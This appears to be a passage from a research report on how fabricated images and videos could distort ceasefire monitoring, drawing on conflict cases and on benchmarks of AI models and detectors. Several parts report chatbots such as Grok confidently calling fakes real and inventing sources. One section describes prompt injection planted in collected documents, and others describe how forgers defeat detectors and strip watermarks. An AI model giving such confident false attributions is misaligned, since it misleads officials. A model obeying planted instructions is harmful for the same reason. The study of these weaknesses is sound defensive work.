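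Israel did bomb Evin prison, so an analyst who checked only whether the attack had happened would have found plenty of confirmation. Alimardani and Gregory (2025), in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World*, point out that the fake clip showed a clean precision strike, while the real bombs killed residents, visitors and prisoners. The Iranian authorities put the death toll at 80. In a dispute about a ceasefire, a fake like this could make a serious violation look minor, or a minor one look serious.

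Officials also pass on fake material that a brief check would have exposed. On 8 May 2025, during the fighting between India and Pakistan, the Pakistani government's X account posted a video that opened with an anti-aircraft gun firing at a jet. Semafor's *Why a decade-old video game still fuels social media hoaxes* (2025) identifies the scene as footage from Arma 3, a 2013 video game. Pakistan's information ministry replied that it had used the clip "for reference". The game's developers had already complained in 2023 that government institutions had shared its footage as real, according to AAP FactCheck's *Video game footage passed off as Iran-Israel conflict*.

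In the Senate a week later, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, reportedly cited a Daily Telegraph front page that called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Full Fact's *Fake Telegraph cover praising Pakistan Air Force spreads online* found that the page was fake and that it misspelt the newspaper's web address. The claim that Dar cited it comes from the press bureau of the Indian government, itself a party to the conflict, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *PIB*.

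Global Voices' *Fake visuals, defamed civilians, and fabricated wars* (2026) describes fabricated visuals and fictional war reports on several major Indian news channels. A deepfake of a Pakistani general admitting the loss of two aircraft also reached mainstream media, according to Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict* (2025).

The Pakistani examples were used for public relations, and there is no sign that anyone ordered an attack because of them. But a foreign ministry that repeats a fake in parliament may also put one in a diplomatic note.

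### News and picture agencies

Newsrooms buy pictures from agencies partly so that they do not have to trace each one themselves. They trust the supplier instead of checking the picture, and when a picture passes through several suppliers, each may assume that an earlier one checked it.

During the 2026 war, pictures from an Iranian agency called SalamPix went to the French agency Abaca Press and from there into German image databases. Der Spiegel removed several that were very likely AI-generated. The Decoder reports that the pictures also affected Die Zeit, Süddeutsche Zeitung, the broadcaster WDR, Stern and others. An Iranian photographer admitted feeding images from a platform of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces, into this supply chain without labelling them. The German editors got the pictures through a French agency and had little reason to suspect a link to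 the Guards.

*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for the Swiss defence agency armasuisse, calls this kind of process "information laundering". Its historical example is a Soviet operation that planted a story in an Indian newspaper in 1983 claiming that a US Army laboratory had created AIDS. The story did not reach a broadcast by the American network CBS until 1987, whereas the Evin clip reached the BBC and Sky News almost immediately.

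A government analyst who finds the same picture in three respected newspapers may count three sources, even though all three bought it from one agency. This is *circular reporting*, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but come from one original.

### A party's complaint

A party to a ceasefire can also take its evidence straight to a joint commission or a mediator. A government's complaint will usually get a hearing even if the evidence is poor. The accuser may hand over only a copy of a video and may control the site of the alleged incident, which makes it hard for investigators to examine the original file or visit the site before someone has rearranged it.

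The closest documented case of a party faking an enemy attack comes from eastern Ukraine in February 2022, when the Minsk ceasefire was still nominally in force. On 18 February, the Russian-backed separatist militia in Donetsk posted a video of supposed Polish-speaking saboteurs trying to blow up chlorine containers near Horlivka. The militia claimed to have foiled the attack and recovered the footage from a saboteur's body. Bellingcat's *Documenting and Debunking Dubious Footage from Ukraine’s Frontlines* (2022) found from the file's metadata that the video was filmed days before the stated date. Business Insider's *Russian media awash with seemingly faked videos* gives the creation date as 8 February and reports that the Russian news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti carried the story.

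Also on 18 February, the separatist leader Denis Pushilin announced in a video message that Ukraine was about to attack and that he was therefore evacuating civilians "today". The Moscow Times (2022) reported that the message had a Telegram upload date of 16 February. On 20 February, the Kremlin's spokesman warned that supposed Ukrainian attacks like these could have "irreparable consequences".

On 22 February, two days before Russia invaded, separatist and Russian media showed another scene, with charred bodies beside a road, and blamed a Ukrainian bomb. An explosives expert and a forensic pathologist examined the footage for Bellingcat's *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’* (2022). They concluded that the scene included staged corpses and that the bomb damage was likely fake.

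These videos gave Russia a public justification for an invasion it had very probably already decided on. Washington had been warning of an invasion before the videos appeared, and Russia's leaders presumably did not learn about Ukrainian intentions from propaganda made by the separatists they backed. There is no indication that an AI system assessed the videos for any government, or that the separatists submitted them to the OSCE mission as a formal complaint.

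### An allied service

Intelligence services often share a conclusion with an ally but keep the underlying material secret to protect their source. The ally then cannot examine the material or tell whether the conclusion comes from an intercepted order or from a Telegram clip that its own analysts have already rejected.

In a hypothetical example, one intelligence service sees a fabricated video of a rocket launch and tells a second service that it has "indications" of a launch. The second passes this on to a third, which already has the same video and now believes it has independent confirmation. No one has lied, and each service has followed normal secrecy rules.

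Someone can also impersonate the ally. Meier mentions a fake video call to the Turkish arms manufacturer Baykar in which someone posed as Ukraine's prime minister. Calling back on a known number would expose the impostor, but an official may feel awkward about ending a prime minister's call to verify it.

### A unit's report to its own command

Armies expect the enemy to deceive them, but they have to rely on reports from their own regiments. A commander is unlikely to treat a video from a subordinate as hostile material, and may be eager to believe it if it contains good news.

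The fullest evidence that units may exploit this trust is in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that maps the front. Since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers had been slipping into places Russia did not control and raising flags there on camera, because outside analysts use such footage to draw their maps. In June 2026, Russian sources began posting large numbers of videos in which AI had added a soldier and a flag to real footage of a village.

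ISW counted at least 35 suspect videos between 1 June and 30 August, with eight in June, 13 in July and 14 in August. Commercial detection software flagged at least ten of them, with high confidence, as altered by AI. It is less certain whether AI altered the other 25 or so. ISW believes the real number of altered videos is higher than the software found, because the software misses some alterations that a trained person can see.

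The background of a doctored image is usually genuine, so checking the location confirms that the picture shows the right village. Analysts have relied heavily on this check, but it does not reveal that a soldier was added to the scene.

ISW thinks some units may want to convince Russia's military leadership that they have met Kremlin deadlines, while others may want to impress the public. It cites the 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade, which a pro-Russian military blogger credited with capturing seven settlements more than 10 kilometres ahead of Russia's actual front line. A Ukrainian military observer had reported in March that the brigade's superiors investigated it for exaggerating earlier gains. This gives the brigade a plausible motive, but does not show that it made the videos or sent them up the chain of command.

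In another case, a video showed an oddly proportioned soldier raising a flag at Bilyi Kolodiaz in the Kharkiv region. A single Telegram source then claimed that a Russian general had dismissed the commanders of the regiment and battalion responsible. If the claim is true, the command learned the video was fake, but only after bloggers on both sides had publicly said so.

In a phone call with Trump on 4 July, Vladimir Putin also emphasised the false claim that Russian forces had captured Kostiantynivka, according to a Kremlin aide. Russian sources had posted at least four confirmed or suspected AI-altered videos from the town on 3 and 4 July. ISW does not show that Putin relied on these videos, and Russian commanders had been exaggerating their gains since at least January.

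These videos appeared during open fighting, but they would matter at least as much in a ceasefire. If an agreement required both armies to hold their positions, a video of a flag in a village could become evidence that the village was on the Russian side of the line. Ukrainian soldiers who had never left the village would then seem to be violating the agreement.

### Intrusion into a monitoring system

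An intruder who can place false material inside a trusted system bypasses nearly all the checks on the material's origin, because it arrives from the usual supplier.

Meier describes a scenario, labeled as hypothetical, in which an attacker breaks into the supply chain of a company that sells satellite images and secretly inserts AI-generated ones into an opponent's intelligence collection. The opponent's analysts have not prepared to verify such images, so they underestimate the number of enemy troops in an area. Their commanders make bad decisions, the army suffers heavy losses there, and internal disputes and investigations follow.

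During a ceasefire, an attacker might add howitzers to an image of an empty withdrawal zone. An image of the same zone from another supplier would probably expose the forgery. But an AI system that compared each new image only with the previous one from the same supplier would report that the guns had come back.

Tampering with a monitoring record could be simpler than faking an image, since deleting one acoustic detection may be enough to hide a violation. Kemp warns of such tampering as a risk but does not describe a known case. The shared coordination centre he proposes would make it harder for either party to claim that the other controlled the data. It would also put people from both sides close to the records, so someone working there might be able to tamper with them without breaking in.

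### Who gains from faking a violation

A party that wants to resume fighting can use a fake violation to present its attack as retaliation, as Russia and the separatists tried to do in 2022. A party that wants to keep the truce may fake a violation to gain leverage in negotiations or to distract from its own troops' conduct. A party can also dismiss genuine evidence as fake. After false images of Benjamin Netanyahu's death spread in March 2026, commentators claimed that real footage of him at a press conference was a deepfake, according to ORF Middle East.

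A third state may benefit if a war continues to tie down its rival. It can take greater risks than the parties because the retaliation will probably fall on someone else. The false warship tracks could have come from such a state, a party testing its abilities, or a skilled hobbyist.

Factions opposed to a truce perhaps have the strongest motive, since a ceasefire may end their influence or leave their aims unmet. On 24 June 2025, the network behind the Evin clip questioned the new ceasefire between Israel and Iran and urged Iranians to keep trying to overthrow their government. If Fittarelli and colleagues are right about who ran the network, people working for the Israeli state were undermining a ceasefire that Israel had just accepted. They may have cared more about regime change than about the truce.

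Some forgers have no position on the ceasefire. A regimental commander may fabricate evidence to keep his job, and Alimardani and Gregory note that wars attract people who try to make money from the surge in attention. An official looking for a strategic motive behind a fake may therefore infer one that didn't exist.

The risk of exposure deters forgers only if they need the trust of someone who would care about the forgery. A government that hopes to persuade a neutral mediator has a lot to lose if its fake is exposed within two days. The separatists in Donetsk needed only a pretext. Investigators had exposed the chlorine video by 23 February, and the invasion still began the next day. A successful fake can also restart a war in which the forger's own soldiers die, but this deters only a forger who wants the truce to last.

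The law is also a weak restraint. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy through perfidy, which means abusing the enemy's trust in the protections of the laws of war. But it permits ruses, including misinformation. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, discusses fake truce announcements, which could be perfidy if soldiers lowered their guard and the forger's side then killed them.

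Article 37 probably does not cover a fake accusation that the enemy has broken a truce, because the accusation is not meant to make anyone rely on legal protection. The parties could prohibit such fakes in the ceasefire agreement, much as the 1993 agreement in Liberia banned propaganda that incited hostilities. But the agreement would not bind a third state or a faction that never signed it.

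## What AI analysis does with fabricated material

A detection model learns from pictures that people have labelled "truck", "soldier" or "rocket launcher". It is trained to reproduce those labels, which don't record whether the scene was real. Given a generated video of a rocket launcher, the model can correctly output "rocket launcher". An official assessing an alleged violation wants to know whether a launcher was at the reported place and time, which the model was not trained to determine.

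The score attached to the label does not help either, because it measures how well the pixels match the label. A forger can show the launcher in sharp focus and good light, so a fake may well score higher than a real launcher that a drone filmed through haze.

On 22 June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, an account on X posted a generated video that supposedly showed Iranian missiles ready for launch. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2025) reported that the missiles matched none of the 25 systems Iran had. A model that labelled them "missiles" would have described the picture correctly. A model trained on Iran's arsenal might have caught the mistake, but a more careful forger would have copied a real missile.

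Software that detects changes between satellite images can miss evidence of fabrication when that evidence is a lack of change. In the altered picture of the US naval base in Bahrain, analysts found vehicles in the same positions as in a genuine image from February 2025, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. Change-detection software would mark the fake damage, but it would find no difference in the vehicles' positions, even though the images were supposedly taken a year apart.

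Knowing that AI made a picture does not settle whether the event it shows happened. *EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate questions, and its test set counts a generated picture as "supported" if it shows a documented situation. If a detector had correctly flagged the Evin prison clip as AI-made, an official would still have been wrong to conclude that nobody had bombed the prison.

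### Grok and the missile trucks

A language model can also offer false support for the claim that fabricated material is real. In June 2025, a generated video showed a seemingly endless line of trucks carrying ballistic missiles out of a mountainside, with rocks that moved by themselves. Users of X asked Grok, the site's chatbot, whether the video was real. BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation* found that Grok's replies repeatedly called it real and cited reports by Newsweek and Reuters.

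A similar case suggests how this happens. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, describes replies in which Grok relied on reporting by CBS News, Newsweek and CNN to vouch for an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. Iran had fired missiles at Israel, so the reporting was accurate and relevant, but it did not show that this video was genuine. During a ceasefire in which both sides allege violations daily, a search will find true reports of shooting to match almost any fake.

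DFRLab also examined 312 Grok replies about one AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. Before X users attached a correction to the post, 31 per cent of the replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and another 3 per cent confirmed damage at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some replies cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

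An official who asked only once would have had no sign that the next answer might contradict the first. Asking several times takes little effort and would have exposed the inconsistency here, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Models also give false origins for footage. The British fact-checker Full Fact asked several of them about a video of a fire in Glasgow that people had shared as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT's answer matched it to footage that an Israeli news outlet had supposedly posted in October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv. The date and street name make the answer look carefully researched, so it would probably mislead a hurried reader more than a vague mistake would.

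A chatbot can mistake even a mark that identifies a fake for evidence that it is real. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, tested chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. One test video presented the false claim that Pakistan had sent ten Chinese-made fighter jets to Iran, and still carried the watermark of Sora, the OpenAI video generator that had produced it. Grok described the clip as a segment from "Sora News", which does not exist.

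### Lost doubts and repeated copies

A summary that leaves out doubts is especially dangerous when the evidence is fake, because those doubts may have been the official's only warning. For example, a model might shorten "Unverified Telegram video appears to show mortar fire" to "Mortar fire".

No one seems to have publicly measured how often this happens in summaries of conflict reports. The nearest evidence is on how often chatbots disclose their own limits. Chomnalez and Marchl found that ChatGPT disclosed its inability to detect AI-generated content in only 2.5 per cent of tests, Gemini in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent. An OpenAI spokesman acknowledged to them that ChatGPT cannot determine whether content is AI-generated.

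AI software can create circular reporting, in which one source appears to be several. When forty accounts repost a clip, each may crop or compress it differently, so a simple check for duplicates fails. Posts that describe the clip in Arabic, Hebrew and English look even less alike. A model that summarises all of them may generate the claim that "multiple sources report" an attack. If someone files that summary in the same database, the next search can retrieve it as another report.

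A count of AI answers can be misleading when they all depend on one source. After a note correcting the fake airport video appeared, Grok cited it in 67 replies as evidence that the video was inauthentic. Those replies were right, but an error in the note could have made them all wrong.

Many copies of a false claim can also crowd out better information. NewsGuard (2025) tested 11 AI models on false claims that spread online in June 2025. In 40 per cent of cases, the models repeated the claim or gave no answer. NewsGuard attributes this to repetition and virality, since accurate reporting on a fast-moving event is often scarce at first. This fits the idea that models give weight to copies, but the audit did not vary the number of copies to test it.

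Software can reduce the problem by grouping files that share the same footage, but it can do less about two witnesses who describe the same online video as though they had been there.

### Events that fit the pattern

People often ask language models to judge what is likely. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) studied models' forecasts during the 2026 war with Iran. One forecast gave an 85 per cent probability of Iranian military retaliation, which was reasonable, and Iran did retaliate. But using a forecast like this to decide whether a video is genuine is dangerous, because a good forger fakes likely events.

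Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows the mistake:

*odds after the video = odds before × (chance of such a video if the attack happened ÷ chance of such a video if it did not)*

An 85 per cent probability that an attack happened means odds of 85 to 15. If forgers would post a convincing video whether or not the attack happened, the video does not change those odds, and the probability stays at 85 per cent. If such a video is twice as likely after a real attack, the odds double to 170 to 15 and the probability rises to about 92 per cent, which still does not confirm the attack.

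An AI system worsens the effect of a fabricated video if it accepts the video as authentic because an attack was likely, then raises the probability of an attack because of the video. This counts the original expectation twice.

AI can also make the opposite error and deny that a real event happened. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked several chatbots about it. Some answers were wildly inaccurate, including "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026). The chatbots may have relied on training data from before the raid without searching for news. An official could get a similar denial about a real attack in a sector that had been quiet for months.

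### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model summarising a document can mistake a sentence in it for an instruction from the user, because it receives both the document and the user's instructions as text. Someone who expects an intelligence service to collect a post or file can therefore plant wording in it to change the summary. The summary might then omit an incident or give one side's claim too much weight, even if everything else in the document is genuine.

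AI Now Institute's *She's investigating the safety and security of AI weapons systems* warns that adversaries could compromise language models and influence military decisions. There is no public record of anyone changing a government's judgement of a ceasefire this way. Developers can limit the damage by restricting what a model may do with collected text. An analyst who reads the original document may also notice that the model's summary does not match it.

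### How current models perform

The most useful published figures come from tests that include genuine pictures as well as false ones, because a model that rejected everything would catch every fake but be worthless to a monitoring mission. Wang and colleagues tested models on 1,527 images, of which 377 showed situations that evidence supported and 1,150 showed false ones. Some models judged the picture alone, while others could also search the web, look for earlier copies and inspect details.

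| Model | False images rejected, picture alone | True images accepted, picture alone | False images rejected, with search | True images accepted, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 80% | 72% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 86% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75% | 70% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 80% | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 29% | 95% | 30% |

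Gemini 3.1 Pro's excellent score in the first column is misleading, because the model also rejected about seven in ten true images. Search barely changed how many false images GPT-5.5 rejected, but it raised the share of the model's answers that gave sufficient evidence from about 4 to 50 per cent. This is useful because an analyst can check a cited source, though half the answers still lacked sufficient evidence.

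False alarms can outnumber correct ones, as with the rifle detector in a buffer zone. Three-quarters of the test images were false, probably a far higher share than a government would receive in ordinary monitoring. Suppose 50 images in 1,000 are false and GPT-5.5 performs as it did in the test with search. It would catch 36 false images and miss 14, but it would also reject about 154 genuine ones, so fewer than one in five of its rejections would be correct.

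Video seems to be harder. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 222 manipulated videos and let them search the web. The best, GPT-5.5, found 61 per cent of the false points and fully explained 43 per cent of the videos.

The averages combine very different results for different types of manipulation. GPT-5.5 found 99 per cent of the false points when editors had added footage from elsewhere to change the apparent scale of an event. It found 14 per cent when someone had used AI to add, remove or replace an object, as a forger might do with a howitzer. When editors had reversed cause and effect, for example by making a victim's retaliation look like an unprovoked attack, it found 55 per cent. This kind of edit needs no generated images, and it can change which side appears to have broken a ceasefire first.

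These results come from unusually difficult fakes about everyday subjects such as sport and product reviews. Yu and colleagues kept only videos that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had failed to recognise as manipulated from the picture alone. They included no genuine videos, so the test does not measure how often a model would reject real footage.

Chomnalez and Marchl made 20 fake videos with Sora, removed the watermarks with a free tool and asked three chatbots two questions about each. Grok failed to identify the videos as fake in 95 per cent of the 40 tests, ChatGPT in 92.5 per cent and Gemini in 78 per cent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that the versions were Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The sample is small, and a refusal to answer counted as a failure. With the watermarks left in, the failure rates fell to 30 per cent for Grok, 7.5 per cent for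 ChatGPT and zero for Gemini, but a forger can remove the watermarks in a few minutes.

Full Fact questioned models about claims it was about to debunk and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its 2026 testing. It did not give the total number of answers, so the error rate is unknown. ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Flash all accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. ChatGPT also described a video game clip of a jet being shot down as real footage of Israel's missile defences.

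OpenAI and Google objected to the method. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact used a developer channel and supplied links to posts rather than the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims in a later test. But Google ran its test after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact checks were probably available for many of the claims. Several models had already corrected themselves by citing those fact checks, but there may be none to cite in the first hours after an incident.

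AI models also reject genuine evidence or misidentify its origin. In August 2025, Grok identified a new photograph of a malnourished girl in Gaza as a 2018 picture from Yemen, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. People then publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation because he had shared it. CJR's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes a test in which none of seven models consistently identified where ten genuine news photographs came from.

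The evidence is thinnest for satellite images. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) uses about 134,000 real and generated images to develop specialised detectors. There appears to be no published test of how general multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text, handle fabricated satellite images. None of these studies tests a government's own system, either. A military system might have better data and stricter instructions than a public chatbot, or it might share most of the same faults.

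### The dispute over reliability

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks generative models are too unreliable for military decision support. She argues in *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett, 2026) that the models invent outputs because they work by probability, and that they are unlikely to cope with situations outside their training data, which are common in war. She also sees little practical difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon if the person using the system tends to accept its output.

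Khlaaf adds that these models fabricate outputs "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". She names no source, model or task for the figure, so we can't treat it as a measured error rate. Published rates vary widely. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims slightly more than 28 per cent of the time. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 per cent of answers about elections contained a factual error. The Sora results were much worse than 50 per cent. None of these figures can be used to estimate the error rate for a summary of radar data.

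Her argument does not depend on the number. She told Democracy Now! that a model used by the Israeli military had misread an Arabic word meaning "payment" as "payload", and that people were added to a target list as a result. In the AI Now Institute's *Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military*, she doubts that human reviewers can catch every mistake. A reviewer who does not read Arabic would have had little chance of catching the "payload" error.

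Others think armies can use these systems if they understand the limits. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) says commanders should balance their enthusiasm with an understanding of what decision-support systems can and cannot do. HCSS's *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025) takes a middle position. It calls generative AI immature and brittle, but accepts that this may not be a serious problem in every military use. It urges particular care with systems that support targeting.

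Some experimental evidence supports using AI for narrow tasks. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a relatively small model, specifically to investigate images. Before this training, it accepted only 51 per cent of true images when it had access to search. Afterwards it accepted 80 per cent and still rejected 78 per cent of false ones, close to the larger models' results. An army could test a specialised system like this on images from its own cameras to learn where it fails.

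But the army has to do the testing, and it may not be doing so. An official at an AI company told Washington Technology (*The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, 2026) that the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military used its tools. Anthropic's officials learned only after the January raid in Venezuela that the military had used the company's tools to plan it.

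The case for using tests to bound errors seems strong when a system has to find flashes in footage from a known camera, because the conditions repeat and people can check the answers. The case is much weaker when the system has to decide whether an anonymous video is genuine. A forger could use the same selection procedure as Yu and colleagues, making several fakes, showing them to a commercial model, and posting one that it accepts. A system's error rate on last year's fakes is weak evidence of how it will perform on material that someone has prepared to defeat it.

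Khlaaf's objection is therefore most convincing against using a general model as the judge of authenticity. It is less convincing against using one to find footage for a person to examine, provided that person can also find what the model missed. Any comparison with human reviewers should also include their mistakes, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which people often did no better than chance at identifying deepfakes.

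### What better models cannot fix

Better models should make many of these errors less often. They could read the Arabic text in a video correctly, notice rocks that move by themselves, recognise a watermark, and search before denying that an event happened. Better software around the model could preserve expressions of doubt and group copies of the same clip.

Other errors remain because the evidence itself is false. Current software can find traces of the added soldier in some of the Russian flag videos. If a future forgery left no trace, even a perfect analysis of the video would lead to the wrong conclusion, and only outside evidence, such as a drone flight over the village, could show that no soldier had been there. Some false evidence already contains no generated pixels to find, such as a staged scene filmed with an ordinary camera or a monitoring log from which someone has deleted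 one explosion.

In such cases, a model's best answer is "I don't know." When reporters from the American radio network NPR asked chatbots about images linked to the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, Claude replied that it could not authenticate them, according to Michigan Public's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025). ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that one image was not from that war, but attributed it to the wrong military operations.

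Some of the tests discourage that kind of restraint. Chomnalez and Marchl counted refusals as failures, and Wang and colleagues allowed only "supported" or "refuted" as verdicts. Both choices make sense for comparing models, but training a system to score well on such tests would teach it to guess. An official judging an alleged attack may instead need to be told that the video is inconclusive.

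## Testing whether footage and images are authentic

General-purpose models often can't tell whether a video is authentic, so officials may use specialised tools instead. A *detector* searches a file for traces of AI generation. A *watermark* is a hidden mark that some AI generators add to everything they make. A *signed record* shows which device or organisation produced a file and whether anyone has changed it since.

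All of these tools examine only the file, so footage of a staged scene shot with a real camera can pass every test.

### Detectors and the traces they look for

Developers train most detectors on real and generated videos until the software can tell them apart. Some detectors measure faint pixel patterns that generators leave in smooth areas such as sky and smoke. Others measure how the picture changes from frame to frame, since generated motion can be slightly irregular. A few use a language model that accepts video to check for implausible content and produce a written explanation of the result.

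Sharing a video destroys much of this evidence. Whenever someone posts a clip on X or forwards it on WhatsApp, the service compresses it and discards fine detail that viewers are unlikely to miss. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos, including war footage, after putting each video through between one and 20 rounds of simulated compression. These are five of the results:

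| Detector | What it examines | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged | Fakes caught if it may flag only 1% of genuine videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | Fine pixel patterns | 12% | 0.5% | 14% |
| D3 | Changes between frames | 74% | 44% | 1% |
| Skyra-RL | Visible content, with a language model | 28% | 2.5% | 11% |
| Ivy-xDetector | Visible content, with a language model | 14% | 5% | 3% |
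| FIRE | Fine pixel patterns | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The middle two columns use each detector's default settings, which range from accepting nearly every video as real to labelling every video fake. The last column gives a fairer comparison, in which none of the 18 detectors caught more than 15 per cent of the fakes.

Researchers often score a detector by the chance that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine video. A score of 50 per cent is no better than guessing. WaveRep scored 93 per cent before compression and close to 50 per cent after five rounds. In one example, a generated picture of a launcher had noise in the sky and smoke that the real picture lacked, but after 20 rounds of compression the noise in the two pictures was nearly indistinguishable. D3 was weaker than WaveRep on uncompressed video, at about 69 per cent, but compression barely affected its score.

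A detector can also wrongly flag genuine footage as AI-generated because of ordinary camera faults, such as a phone repeatedly refocusing or producing grainy pictures in the dark. D3's false-alarm rate was 39 percentage points higher on genuine videos with such faults than on other genuine videos. Many ceasefire violations happen at night, so a soldier's authentic recording of an attack may well be grainy enough to be flagged.

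Fakes of violent events can also be harder to detect than other fakes. Ivy-xDetector's detection rate fell to about a third when the fakes showed war, crime, disasters or security-camera footage. Liu and colleagues think this is because genuine footage of these events is also chaotic and low-quality.

### New generators

Developers train a detector on output from the generators available at the time, but a forger can use a newer one. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) made 16,056 clips with nine recent generators. Each clip began with the first frame of a real video of a war, a disaster or another event with serious social consequences.

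On older public tests, seven conventional detectors scored between 68 and 99 per cent by the measure described above. On the new clips, their average score was between 44 and 57 per cent, depending on the generator. The older tests also used different subjects, so new generators may not account for the whole drop. When set to flag 5 per cent of genuine videos, the detectors caught between 3 and 8 per cent of fakes on average, whereas flagging 5 per cent of all videos at random would have caught 5 per cent of fakes.

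The older tests were also a poor guide to which detector to buy. Among six detectors scored on the same public test, the one ranked second came last on the new clips, and the one ranked last came third.

Detectors built on language models caught fewer fake videos when the generator started from real images. On average, they caught 71 per cent of videos generated from text alone, 43 per cent of those generated from a real first frame, and 28 per cent of those generated from real first and last frames. A forger could exploit this by using a genuine drone photograph of a howitzer as the first frame and generating only the firing. In a separate test that simulated sharing on social media, the average catch rate of such detectors fell from 46 to 1.4 per cent.

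### Commercial and government tools

Commercial tools seem to do much better on still images. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos that had circulated on social media, mostly about American politics. The most accurate commercial tool, Reality Defender, classified 94 per cent of the images correctly. It missed about 6 per cent of the fakes, and its overall accuracy implies that it flagged four of the 32 genuine images as fake.

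The results for video were much worse. Three commercial tools were right about 45, 75 and 77 per cent of the videos, while calling every video fake would have scored 82 per cent. The published rates imply that one tool, AI or Not, caught 83 per cent of the fakes but flagged 19 of the 32 genuine videos. Another, Hive, flagged only about three genuine videos but missed 66 per cent of the fakes. (The paper's discussion describes that 66 per cent as genuine videos that Hive called fake, but the accuracy figures add up only if they are fakes that it missed.)

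Lin and colleagues also tested three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Each missed more than 80 per cent of the fake images. The programme has ended and the detectors may no longer get updates, so this is weak evidence about the detectors intelligence services use now. But it does suggest that a government can't buy a detector once and expect it to keep working. The test may also understate how well all the tools work, because it counted memes and simple edits as fakes, which software built to find AI generation may reasonably not flag.

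Better tuning can fix some of the weakness. On a collection of deepfakes that circulated in 2024, three open-source models identified between 61 and 69 per cent of images correctly, against 82 per cent for the best commercial tool. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised the accuracy of one open-source approach to 81 per cent just by tuning it better. But no commercial system reached 90 per cent on that collection, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

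### What a flag is worth

Even a far better detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a government receives 1,000 clips, of which 20 are fabricated, and its detector catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine clips. The detector flags 18 fakes and 49 genuine clips, so only 27 per cent of the flagged clips are fake.

Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 clips are fabricated, as might happen if the government collects anonymous posts just after a serious incident. The same detector flags 270 fakes and 35 genuine clips, so 89 per cent of the flagged clips are fake. But it misses 30 fakes, compared with two in the first batch.

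A clip flagged by a detection tool is much less likely to be fake if it came from a mission's own camera than if it came from an unknown Telegram account. To interpret the flag, an official needs to know roughly how common fakes are from that source, which may be unknown early in a crisis.

Real detectors would do much worse on heavily shared video. If WaveRep performed as it did for Liu and colleagues, then at the 1 per cent setting it would catch about three of the 20 fakes in the first batch and flag about ten genuine clips. D3 at its default setting would catch about 15 fakes but flag about 430 genuine clips.

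### Watermarks

A watermarking system makes tiny changes to an image's pixels that people can't see but a matching decoder can read. ORF Middle East reports that the decoder for Google's system, SynthID, helped to expose the altered picture of the naval base in Bahrain. A match is usually strong evidence that a particular company's AI made or edited the image, even if nothing in the scene looks odd.

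The absence of a watermark is weak evidence that an image is genuine. A forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or remove the one it adds. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that sophisticated actors can remove even the most robust invisible watermarks. It cites experiments that removed nearly all the marks with little loss of quality.

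A forger can also add an AI watermark to a genuine recording so that it appears synthetic. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack, a term they also use for making a fake look authentic.

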